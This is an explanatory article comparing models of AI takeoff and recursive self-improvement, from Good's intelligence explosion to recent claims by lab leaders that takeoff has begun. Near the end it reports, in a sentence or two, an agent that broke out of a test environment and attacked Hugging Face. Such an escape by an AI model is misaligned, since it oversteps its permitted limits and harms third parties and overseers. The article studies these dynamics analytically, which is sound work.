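# Signs that the transition to transformative AI has begun before AI matches top human researchers

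## Transformative AI and the classic models of takeoff

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence, on the world or on its own development, to far exceeding human ability. Some researchers and company leaders hold that takeoff has already begun, although no AI system can yet do the whole job of a top human AI researcher, which includes choosing what to work on. Most older theories put the start later, and they disagree about what counts as the start.

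AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", and says that the criteria for whether this has happened are generally ambiguous. As a result, two theorists can agree about every event, yet one can report a takeoff of ten years and the other a takeoff of ten weeks because they measure from different starting points.

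All of these theories share a few terms. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more; it is "full" when the loop needs no human. Effective compute, a term from Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and also finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. It can limit a speed-up, because a laboratory with enough chips to test ten ideas a day gains little from an AI that generates a thousand.

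### The intelligence explosion

The fast model goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

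Good put no figure on how long the explosion would last, but he plainly expected it to be quick. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers starting with a machine whose potential matched a small lizard's and then spending many times as much on one that matched a human baby's. For slightly more money they could have a baby Newton. People could then teach the machine its own construction and ask it for a better design. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science, with medicine making giant strides every month. The 1965 article has a similar guess, that doubling the cost of a machine of ordinary human intellect might be enough for ultraintelligence. Human level, on this view, is a point that the technology passes through quickly. (His dates were wrong. The 1962 essay guessed 1978, and the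 later article, in a passage that organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations reproduces, thought the machine more probable than not within the twentieth century.)

In Good's model, the intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already beats every human at every kind of intellectual work, including AI research. So the transition can't begin before AI matches top human researchers, more or less by definition. Good thought that just before such a machine existed, the best intellectual feats would probably come from people and machines working in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the human supplying imagination. Remarkable work by such teams would therefore belong to the period before the explosion.

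Nearly fifty years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to turn Good's argument into a question about rates of return. He asked how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. As the team drew out a control rod in steps, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time, until a last pull of twelve inches, after which it kept climbing. At that point k was only 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes.

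Yudkowsky uses k to sort the possibilities, though he says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds. With k below one, each round of self-improvement yields less than the last and the process dies out. With k slightly above one, AI gradually adds to the kind of growth the world economy already has, a view he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. An explosion needs both k well above one and fast reinvestment, which means that the AI can improve by rewriting its own code or renting more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. He thought this case the most likely, mainly because of human evolution. Natural selection is slow and blind, yet it did not need ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors. He argued that if a blind search met no steep rise in difficulty, a mind that redesigns itself should not meet one either. The weak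 point is the step from brains to software, and Yudkowsky concedes that difficulty almost certainly rises differently in the two cases.

Yudkowsky measures takeoff from the point when a string of self-improvements becomes self-sustaining and "does not level off". The time from there to superintelligence, meaning ability far above the human level, "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He calls Good's threshold for starting this process sufficient but far more than necessary. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it cannot write a paper on computer science. An AI less clever than human computer scientists might therefore set off the explosion if it tried many more changes than they could and put each gain straight back into the search. His upper bound is an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster and in many parallel copies, and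 his median guess is significantly below that.

The best-known text on fast takeoff allows that takeoff could start before AI matches top human researchers. It also describes the opposite possibility, in which an AI contributes little until it can do computer science about as well as people can, and human researchers have to make the improvements until then. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he had no strong evidence for choosing between the two.

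An observer just before his starting point would see gains that rise and then stop, something like Fermi's trace. He expected any self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range in between where it would make slow, steady progress alone. Years of steady progress with human help would fit his theory, and an observer could learn little from them about how near the threshold was.

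The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's takeoff runs from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, so the clock starts at human level by definition. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives the formula behind these cases:

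Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI itself supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls, and it slows down if recalcitrance rises quickly enough. Bostrom calls the level at which most of the effort comes from the AI the "crossover", and in his sketch it lies above human level. He writes that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost".

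### Christiano's output test

An early version of the gradual view appears in a 2008 debate described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson, disagreeing with Yudkowsky, expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed a more precise test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". As quoted by AI Impacts, he considers takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

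The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. Without it, a growing economy would pass automatically, because any year in which output doubles falls within a four-year span in which output at least doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. At 3% a year, the baseline in Christiano's essay, output takes more than 23 years to double. His "slow" takeoff is therefore faster than any growth the world economy has known. He pointed out that it implies AI matters sooner, since weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones arrive.

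Christiano argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that is already worth a great deal. If incredibly powerful AI can double output in a year, very powerful AI might increase it by 50%, and he thought the weaker AI would probably come years earlier. The obvious counterexample is the chimpanzee, which has a brain much like a human one but almost no technology. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers do aim at it, so he expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly.

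Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in 2021 and rejected this step. He argued that a precursor can have 95% of the technology and almost none of the effect. An hour before the Chicago nuclear pile went critical, it was nearly critical but produced little power. He also doubted that intermediate systems would overcome regulation and habit fast enough to affect world output. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year right up to an abrupt end. Real cases support both Christiano's pattern, which fits technologies whose value rises with each increment of performance, and Yudkowsky's, which fits technologies with a threshold. These cases don't establish which kind AI research is.

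Even if Christiano is right and takeoff is slow, it can feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* models a simple economy in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. AI output triples every year, and the figures below hold human output fixed at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
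| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this economy passes the test for a slow takeoff. But at the end of year 2, two years before the one-year doubling begins, AI accounts for only a tenth of output. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the same calculation gives a fast takeoff. The one-year doubling then begins when AI output is an eighth of human output, and the economy has grown by less than 13% over the previous four years.

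Christiano's test specifies an order of events but no single starting event. The closest thing to one is the beginning of the four-year doubling, which statisticians could identify only afterwards. Just before it, an observer would see AI earning large sums and growth rising slightly above its usual rate. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarizes the gradualist story as one in which the world already looks "pretty crazy" by the time AI matches people across the board. The test doesn't depend on how good AI is at AI research in those early years, so it allows a takeoff to start while humans are still better at it.

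### From 20% of tasks to 100%

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff as a length of time instead of using labels. The period runs from when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could perform all of them. This measure tracks what AI is able to do, whether or not employers have put it to work.

The model treats the distance between the two points as a gap in effective compute. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, though he is very uncertain in both directions. He expected effective compute to rise at least fivefold a year during the transition, and possibly a hundredfold, as spending grew and chips and algorithms improved. A gap of 10,000 would take a little under six years to close at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate. Even without a sudden jump, the transition from partial to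 full automation would take only a few years.

AI's own contribution to research does part of the work. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, Davidson's cautious estimate is that it will also have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and development, speeding progress up by a factor of about 1.3. A bolder estimate is 40% of the tasks and a factor of 1.8. The gain is modest at first because the tasks that still need people hold up the rest, and it grows as those tasks dwindle. In his simulations this feedback shortens the transition by a factor of about 2.5. (How far such feedback can carry itself depends on how quickly research gets harder, a separate and disputed quantity.)

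Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive work arrives by 2100, he gave a 50% chance that the transition would take under three years and about an 80% chance that it would take under ten. He warned that these numbers were not robust. They depend heavily on how much computation such an AI requires. His median estimate was 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement is 10^31, the chance of a transition under three years rises to about 70%. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation of cognitive work, largely because the computers that train a model can then run an enormous number of copies of it to do research.

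The main argument for a longer transition is that the methods that automate the first 20% of tasks may not work for the rest. Davidson notes that people may have already automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to a machine that can do everything. AI has large advantages in memory, speed and tasks with plentiful training data, so it could automate the tasks that suit these strengths early and the rest much later. He gave about a 40% chance that the transition would take more than five years.

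Davidson's probability of a transition in under three years falls from about 50% to about 30% if the transition is measured from 20% to 100% automation of tasks in AI research and development, rather than in the wider economy. Automation starts earlier there in his model, so the transition measured this way starts earlier and takes longer.

For the same reason, an observer just before Davidson's starting point would probably find AI already doing a substantial share of AI research, while most other workplaces had changed little. He expected laboratories to adopt AI with few delays and everyone else to adopt it slowly. He guessed that, if people keep advanced AI under control, its deployment would take around ten years to spread from 20% of the economy's tasks to more than 95%, whereas AI would go from being able to do 20% of them to being able to do more than 95% in about three. He gave a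 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when the first system able to disempower humanity appeared.

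## What it would mean for a takeoff to begin early

The classic theories disagree about when a takeoff begins, and so do the people who say that one is already under way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and Fortune (2025) explained takeoff as the moment AI begins to self-improve. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a takeoff "towards fully automated AI R&D" as happening now. Clark means a longer process, which ends at roughly the point where Bostrom's takeoff begins.

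The term recursive self-improvement is used just as inconsistently. In a research note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people. METR dropped the term and asks about "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced the vocabulary from Good onwards and found that most of the terms never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term most broadly, applying it even when humans still do almost all of the work, and even when the gains "quickly fizzle out".

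### Four criteria for onset

Onset is the point at which a takeoff counts as having begun, under a stated criterion. Claims of an early onset usually rest on one of these four:

1. Contribution: AI does some of the work of building better AI.
2. Speed-up: AI has made capability gains faster by a set factor, such as two.
3. Self-sustaining acceleration: each gain produces enough further research to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress.
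4. Economic transformation: AI is visibly changing the wider economy.

AI's contribution to AI development is the easiest to establish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, like people at any other technology company. Then they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. Anthropic treats "full" recursive self-improvement as a further step.

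The speed-up criterion needs a measured rate, an earlier period to compare it with, and a cause. If a laboratory triples its stock of chips and its models then improve twice as fast, capability gains have doubled in speed, but AI didn't do it. The factor itself is a convention. (Anthropic uses two.)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), by a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, strictly defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that would keep accelerating even if the number of chips and the number of human researchers both stayed fixed. Holding these fixed rules out the most obvious other causes of acceleration. Tadepalli says some version of the feedback loop already operates, because AI companies report that AI speeds up their research. That leaves open whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

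People often add a further condition to this criterion, that humans are no longer involved. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defines an intelligence explosion as a process that at some point becomes self-sustaining and "no longer requires human intervention". But in Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate indefinitely even if AI never takes over every research task, provided that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks fast enough and the same chips yield enough additional AI labor. Both conditions are necessary. If AI only becomes more efficient to run, the tasks that need people limit progress, and if it only learns to do more kinds of task, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work.

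Christiano's doubling test is the most exact version of the economic criterion. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes another version, Tobias Baumann's proposal to track how quickly the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI systems rises. Baumann wanted to avoid asking when AI reaches "human level", since it will probably pass people in some fields long before others.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how far apart the criteria are. AI writes four-fifths of its code, and work that would take twelve months without AI takes ten, so capability gains come 1.2 times as fast. The next model raises the speedup to 1.3 and the one after that to 1.35, and then it hardly changes. The economy still grows at 3% a year. The takeoff began some time ago by the contribution criterion but hasn't begun by the other three, and on this trend the speedup will never reach a factor of two.

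Real reports make the same distinctions. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk say that we are now in the singularity, which the article defines as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. The article also says that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still choose the research goals and check the results. It adds that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies would have to redesign how they work and governments would have to develop expertise. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI contributes to its own improvement but denies that this leads to self-sustaining acceleration or a fast takeoff.

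The four needn't arrive in order. AI could transform the economy without self-sustaining acceleration in research if employers adopt it everywhere while it improves mainly because companies keep buying chips. A self-sustaining process could also start so weakly that the total speed-up stays far below a factor of two for years.

### The two-phase picture

Much of the resistance to the idea that a takeoff could begin early comes from picturing AI progress in two phases. In the first, humans do all the research, and progress is steady enough to extrapolate, until they eventually build a superintelligence. In the second, the superintelligence does all the research and makes years of progress in days or weeks, because slow human researchers no longer hold it back. With nothing between the two phases, the question of an early start hardly arises.

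An essay from the GPT-4 era, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum from the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls Good's picture "too all-or-nothing". Models at the time could not take over AI research, but they could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. According to the essay, researchers will hand over a small part of their work at first, which will make the next generation of models somewhat easier to build. That generation will handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers will hand over more, and each round will speed up the whole field more than the last. After enough rounds, AI will do all the work of building AI. This end state resembles Good's, but research may have become enormously faster before any superintelligence exists.

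The essay says this loop "could be getting started now", but its evidence is thin. Several researchers told the author that language models made them meaningfully more productive, and one put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. The forecast also depends on the loop running for many cycles without meeting a fundamental obstacle. The essay does not specify how much of the acceleration comes before full automation and how much after.

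Suppose that AI does its share of a research project instantly and people take as long as ever to do the rest. The project runs 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of the work, twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Even if the handover is perfectly smooth, most of the acceleration in this example comes with the last few percent. The essay's argument removes the gap between the two phases, but someone who accepts all of it can still expect the dramatic part to come late.

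The two-phase picture also assumes a single machine that improves itself. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* calls this the legacy view and says that in practice, people work with many specialized tools that speed up one another's development. For example, better experiment tracking helps researchers in every area, and faster training allows more experiments. A takeoff may therefore occur in a whole research system, and its start may not be an event in any one model's development.

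### A threshold that is not a level of intelligence

If the start doesn't wait for a superintelligence, something else has to mark it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a "recursive reproduction number", a relative of the k that Yudkowsky borrowed from Fermi's reactor. Epidemiologists use a similar number for the new infections that each case causes. Burtsev's number tells how much further gain each gain in AI's research ability produces, once the growing difficulty of research has taken its toll:

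R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the recursive gain, or how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The term χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. The last term, σ, is the rate at which improvements get harder to find as AI gets better.

Suppose an improvement could make research 8% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost in practice, and the improvement also uses up enough easy ideas to make further progress 5% harder. The remaining benefit is 4%, so R is 4/5, or 0.8. If the laboratory gets better at checking and using what its AI produces, so that it keeps three-quarters of the benefit, the gain is 6% and R rises above one, to 6/5, or 1.2, even though the model itself has not improved.

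The effect of crossing is easiest to see with a single gain of 10%. In this simplified version, each round's gain is the previous round's gain multiplied by R, and the totals are the sums of these gains.

| Round | Gain if R = 0.5 | Total | Gain if R = 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 17.5% | 14.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 18.8% | 17.3% | 53.7% |
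| 5 | 0.6% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 74.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 20.0% | 51.6% | 259.6% |

If R is 0.5, the total gain levels off at 20%, while if R is 1.2, each round adds more than the one before. Processes with R just below and just above 1 look similar at first. After three rounds, the total gain is about 27% if R is 0.9 and 33% if R is 1.1, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. With R at 0.9, the total eventually levels off at 100%, a large but finite improvement.

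Burtsev concludes that self-amplifying improvement begins when the research system crosses this stability boundary, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence". The system includes the human researchers, and R can exceed one while they still do much of the work. The AI's ability still matters, because a better model will usually help research more, and in Burtsev's simulations operational closure rises with capability. But a laboratory with a modest model and quick, reliable testing could cross the boundary before a rival with a better model whose results wait for human review.

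A chart of progress is also an unreliable guide to when a takeoff begins. In the simplest version of the model, more chips, money or researchers speed up the rounds without changing R. Progress can therefore be rapid without any self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin too gradually for anyone to notice. Burtsev says that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

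The delay before an improvement leads to better research also limits how fast gains can grow. With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, Burtsev's formula implies that an extra gain can't double in less than about 1.9 years, however much research the laboratory does. If the delay falls to three months, the minimum doubling time falls to just under a year.

An explosion can stall even after R rises above one. As researchers exhaust the ideas within one approach, σ rises, and R can fall back below one until somebody finds a new approach. Burtsev runs several scenarios. Without feedback, artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI with broad competence, arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With feedback that never lifts R to one, they arrive after about 21 and 74 years. If R rises slightly above one and falls back before AGI, they arrive after 13 and 25 years. In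 the strongest scenario, both arrive within five years, less than six months apart.

These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and chose feedback strengths that would produce different kinds of outcome, since nobody has measured the feedback directly. In the weak-feedback case, AI brings superintelligence forward by 22 years without ever meeting the self-sustaining criterion, so AI's contribution can be large even if the criterion is never met.

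It may also be a mistake to look for onset inside a single company. Suppose that each of two laboratories turns a gain of 10% into a further 7% for itself and, through published research and shared tools, 4% for the other. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains would shrink with each round and die out. But when both gain 10%, each then gains a further 11%, so the pair keeps growing.

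### How early onset compares with the classic models

Claims that takeoff begins early differ from the fast and slow models mainly in what they count as the start. The first four rows below are the classic models, and the last three are criteria that people use to argue for an early start.

| View | What starts the clock | Must AI match top researchers first? | What an observer sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
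| Fast: Good and Bostrom | A machine that equals people (Bostrom) or far surpasses them (Good) | Yes | A leap in AI's abilities |
| Fast: Yudkowsky | Self-improvements that stop levelling off | No | Gains that rise and stall, then one that doesn't |
| Slow: Christiano | The start of a four-year doubling of world output | No | AI earning large sums, growth slightly above normal |
| Gradual: Davidson | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | No | AI doing much of AI research |
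| Early: contribution | AI helping to build AI | No | Researchers handing over routine work |
| Early: speed-up | Gains some set factor faster because of AI | No | A steeper trend in capabilities |
| Early: self-sustaining | A reproduction number above one | No | Possibly nothing unusual |

The labels "fast" and "slow" are a poor guide to timing. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that Christiano's model is about smoothness. In a smooth takeoff, AI starts contributing to AI development early, while in a sharp one it hardly contributes until near the end. The smooth takeoff may well reach the same point sooner as a result.

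Fast and slow views of takeoff differ on what people outside the laboratories would notice. A later Planned Obsolescence essay describes a fast view on which full automation of AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, while batteries, materials, robots and other physical technology barely change until afterwards, when the physical world changes suddenly. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines that build chips and the rest of the hardware, so physical technology visibly speeds up before AI can do all of a scientist's work.

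A takeoff that has begun by any of the last three criteria could be as hard to see from outside as the first months of a takeoff under the fast view. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares the change to a car speeding up from 200 miles an hour to 300. The people inside would feel an enormous difference, but a bystander would see a very fast car at either speed. Ball thinks most of the public and most policymakers may miss the early stages of even a dramatic acceleration, because AI already improves faster than they can follow.

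Two commenters on a short post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about which model of takeoff to use. The first wrote that theorists used to equate takeoff with the time between AGI and superintelligence, but the world instead got AI with very uneven abilities. This AI falls short of AGI, yet it beats most people in some areas and already makes programmers and mathematicians more productive. The commenter therefore thought that takeoff had begun, under quite different conditions from the ones people used to model. The second commenter replied that the conditions were not so different, because Christiano had argued that the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal. The second commenter added that the world had clearly not changed that much yet, so anyone who thinks takeoff has already begun should call it a fast one.

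The two were using different criteria. Higher productivity among programmers is evidence that AI is contributing, whereas Christiano's test concerns the whole economy. A takeoff that began with AI helping programmers could still turn out to be slow by that test. The reply can call it fast today only by also assuming that the strongest systems will arrive too soon for that to happen.

### Whether any useful tool would count

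The main objection to dating a takeoff from AI's first contributions is that ordinary engineering tools contribute too. AI Prospects gives the example of the software Theano. Researchers once worked out by hand, for each family of models, the formulas for adjusting a neural network when it makes an error. Theano and its successors automated this work. Far more people could then use neural networks, and the deep learning boom followed, helped by large datasets and graphics chips. Theano sped up AI research a great deal, but its release would not count as the start of a takeoff under any of the classic theories.

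Counting only tools that are themselves AI doesn't help much. Ord's examples of AI partly automating AI research include a system that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and another that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. If any contribution counts, the takeoff is at least ten years old, and saying that it has begun is uninformative. A takeoff has no obvious starting point at all on the engineer Eric Drexler's view, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarizes. Technology has always fed into better technology, so Drexler sees self-improvement as a continuum, from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself.

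The usual reply is that most tools give a gain once and then stop. Programmers can run a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, on its own code. Suppose this makes the compiler 20% faster, and the time saved goes into finding further shortcuts. Even on the generous assumption that speed turns directly into improvement, the total gain rises to 24% on the second pass and 24.8% on the third, and never exceeds 25%. In Burtsev's terms, the compiler's reproduction number is 0.2. A compiler can also only compile, whereas successive AI models can do harder and more varied work, so people can keep handing over tasks that the previous model couldn't do, including deciding which tools to use.

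This difference is real, but it shifts the argument from how much AI contributes to whether each generation helps more than the last, which a growing share of AI work doesn't establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more participation by AI is not in itself a sustained process of improvement, and that a better component need not make the whole system better at research. For example, AI could write all of a laboratory's code while progress was still limited by the compute available for experiments. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) is stricter, arguing that even if AI has demonstrably become better at improving AI over a few generations, that doesn't imply lasting acceleration.

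AI must contribute to its own development before it can speed that development up or make the speed-up self-sustaining. Burtsev advises looking at whether each increase in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. A laboratory could start by comparing how much each of its last few models sped up work on its successor, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure.

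## The case that the takeoff has begun

Altman made the claim most plainly in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his personal blog, where he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less weird than one would expect. His modest evidence was that scientists were saying AI had made them two or three times more productive, and that the same tools could speed up AI research. Altman conceded that this was not an AI rewriting its own code without help, but he called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He was using the contribution criterion, with no minimum for how much AI had to help.

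Altman also pointed to two feedback loops outside research. Revenue from AI pays for more data centers, which run stronger AI, which brings in more revenue. Robots that can mine, drive trucks and run factories could build more robots, and eventually chip plants. He thought the first loop had already started and the second wasn't far off.

Altman expected the change to feel manageable, because progress follows "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But an exponential curve looks like that from every point on it. Anything that doubles each year grows eightfold in three years, whether it starts in 1995 or 2025, so the shape of the curve can't show that the takeoff began in one year rather than the other. His claim has to rest on what AI had recently started to do in research.

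Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, thought that Altman might be right and cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from the AI researcher Jeff Clune and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. The agent rewrites its own program one change at a time and archives each working version so that later versions can branch from it. After 80 generations, its score on a standard coding benchmark had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements still helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the agent had improved the program around the model. Altman was writing about building better models, and this result is some way from that.

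Other readers focused more on the essay's tone. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, treated it as a serious piece meant to persuade as well as inform. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay but objected that he was reassuring people about a change that will go badly by default.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". A few days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. Quiroz-Gutierrez also points out that, in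 Altman's gradual picture, any new ability can count as a further sign that the change has arrived. This makes Altman's claim hard to refute and therefore not very informative.

### Ball, Amodei and Linch

The case rests mainly on statements by four people, of whom only Altman uses the word takeoff. Dean Ball's argument also relies on the contribution criterion. He wrote in Hyperdimensional in February 2026 that America's leading laboratories "have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering operations". He expected their effective workforces, counting AI agents, to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. He doubted that any recognizable event would mark the change, and thought that in an important sense it was already happening.

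Ball left open how much automation would speed up progress. He imagined a laboratory with 800 people hunting for small efficiency gains and 200 looking for new approaches. Human researchers make training about four times as efficient each year, according to a figure he takes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ball suggested that automated researchers might raise the yearly gain to fortyfold, eightfold or only 4.8-fold. Because efficiency gains multiply, two ordinary years produce a sixteenfold gain, and an eightfold gain equals a year and a half of ordinary progress. Of Ball's three cases, only the fortyfold gain, which he thought unlikely, would at least double the pace.

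Amodei (2026) made the stronger claim seven months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. His claim fits the speed-up criterion and gives a cause, but he did not say by what factor progress had sped up.

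The boldest statement came in November from the newsletter writer Linch. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement, defined as runaway acceleration. This is the self-sustaining criterion, but the main evidence, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, meets only the speed-up criterion. Linch expects the speed-up to grow from twofold to fourfold and then eightfold because Linch sees no strong reason for the acceleration to stop. That is the weakest step in the argument, since the speed-up could equally well level off after one doubling. Linch considers that possibility, and thinks even a one-time doubling could bring AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field as early as 2028 or 2029.

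### The argument in four premises

Put together, the four statements suggest a stronger argument than any of them makes alone:

1. Takeoff is a process and not an event, and it has begun once AI's help in building AI makes AI improve faster.
2. The loop from better AI to better AI research already runs through the AI companies as a whole, with people inside it.
3. AI is improving faster than before, and AI itself is a main cause.
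4. Nothing in the loop requires AI to equal the best researchers first.

If all four are true, the takeoff has begun, even though people still choose what to work on.

Treating takeoff as a gradual process is a choice of definition, and so is deciding when that process starts. One can agree that takeoff is gradual and still put its start later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts that recursive self-improvement doesn't start at a precise moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point where it has "clearly begun in earnest". By then, people would be increasingly out of the loop, and one could expect each advance to bring the next one sooner, through what would once have been many years of progress. Mowshowitz treats 2027 as a possible date for this point.

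There is good evidence that the loop, in which AI models help to build their successors, already exists. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that its staff had used early versions to improve the training of later ones, in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a less obvious part of the loop. Specialist companies hire experts, for example in cross-border buyouts, to design simulated offices with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI laboratories buy thousands of these environments for their models to practice in. AI agents now help to make the environments, starting with interviewing the expert, so each model can speed up the production of training environments for its successor.

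Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on what the "self" is, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It counts only if the "self" is the whole company, including its staff, because no current model could run the loop alone.

The premise about speed is entirely empirical and needs the most measurement, of both the pace and what is causing it. Linch writes that AI accounts for almost all of the acceleration at Anthropic, but METR's own guess was about 80%. Even if METR is right, it studied only one company, while Amodei's claim covers the industry.

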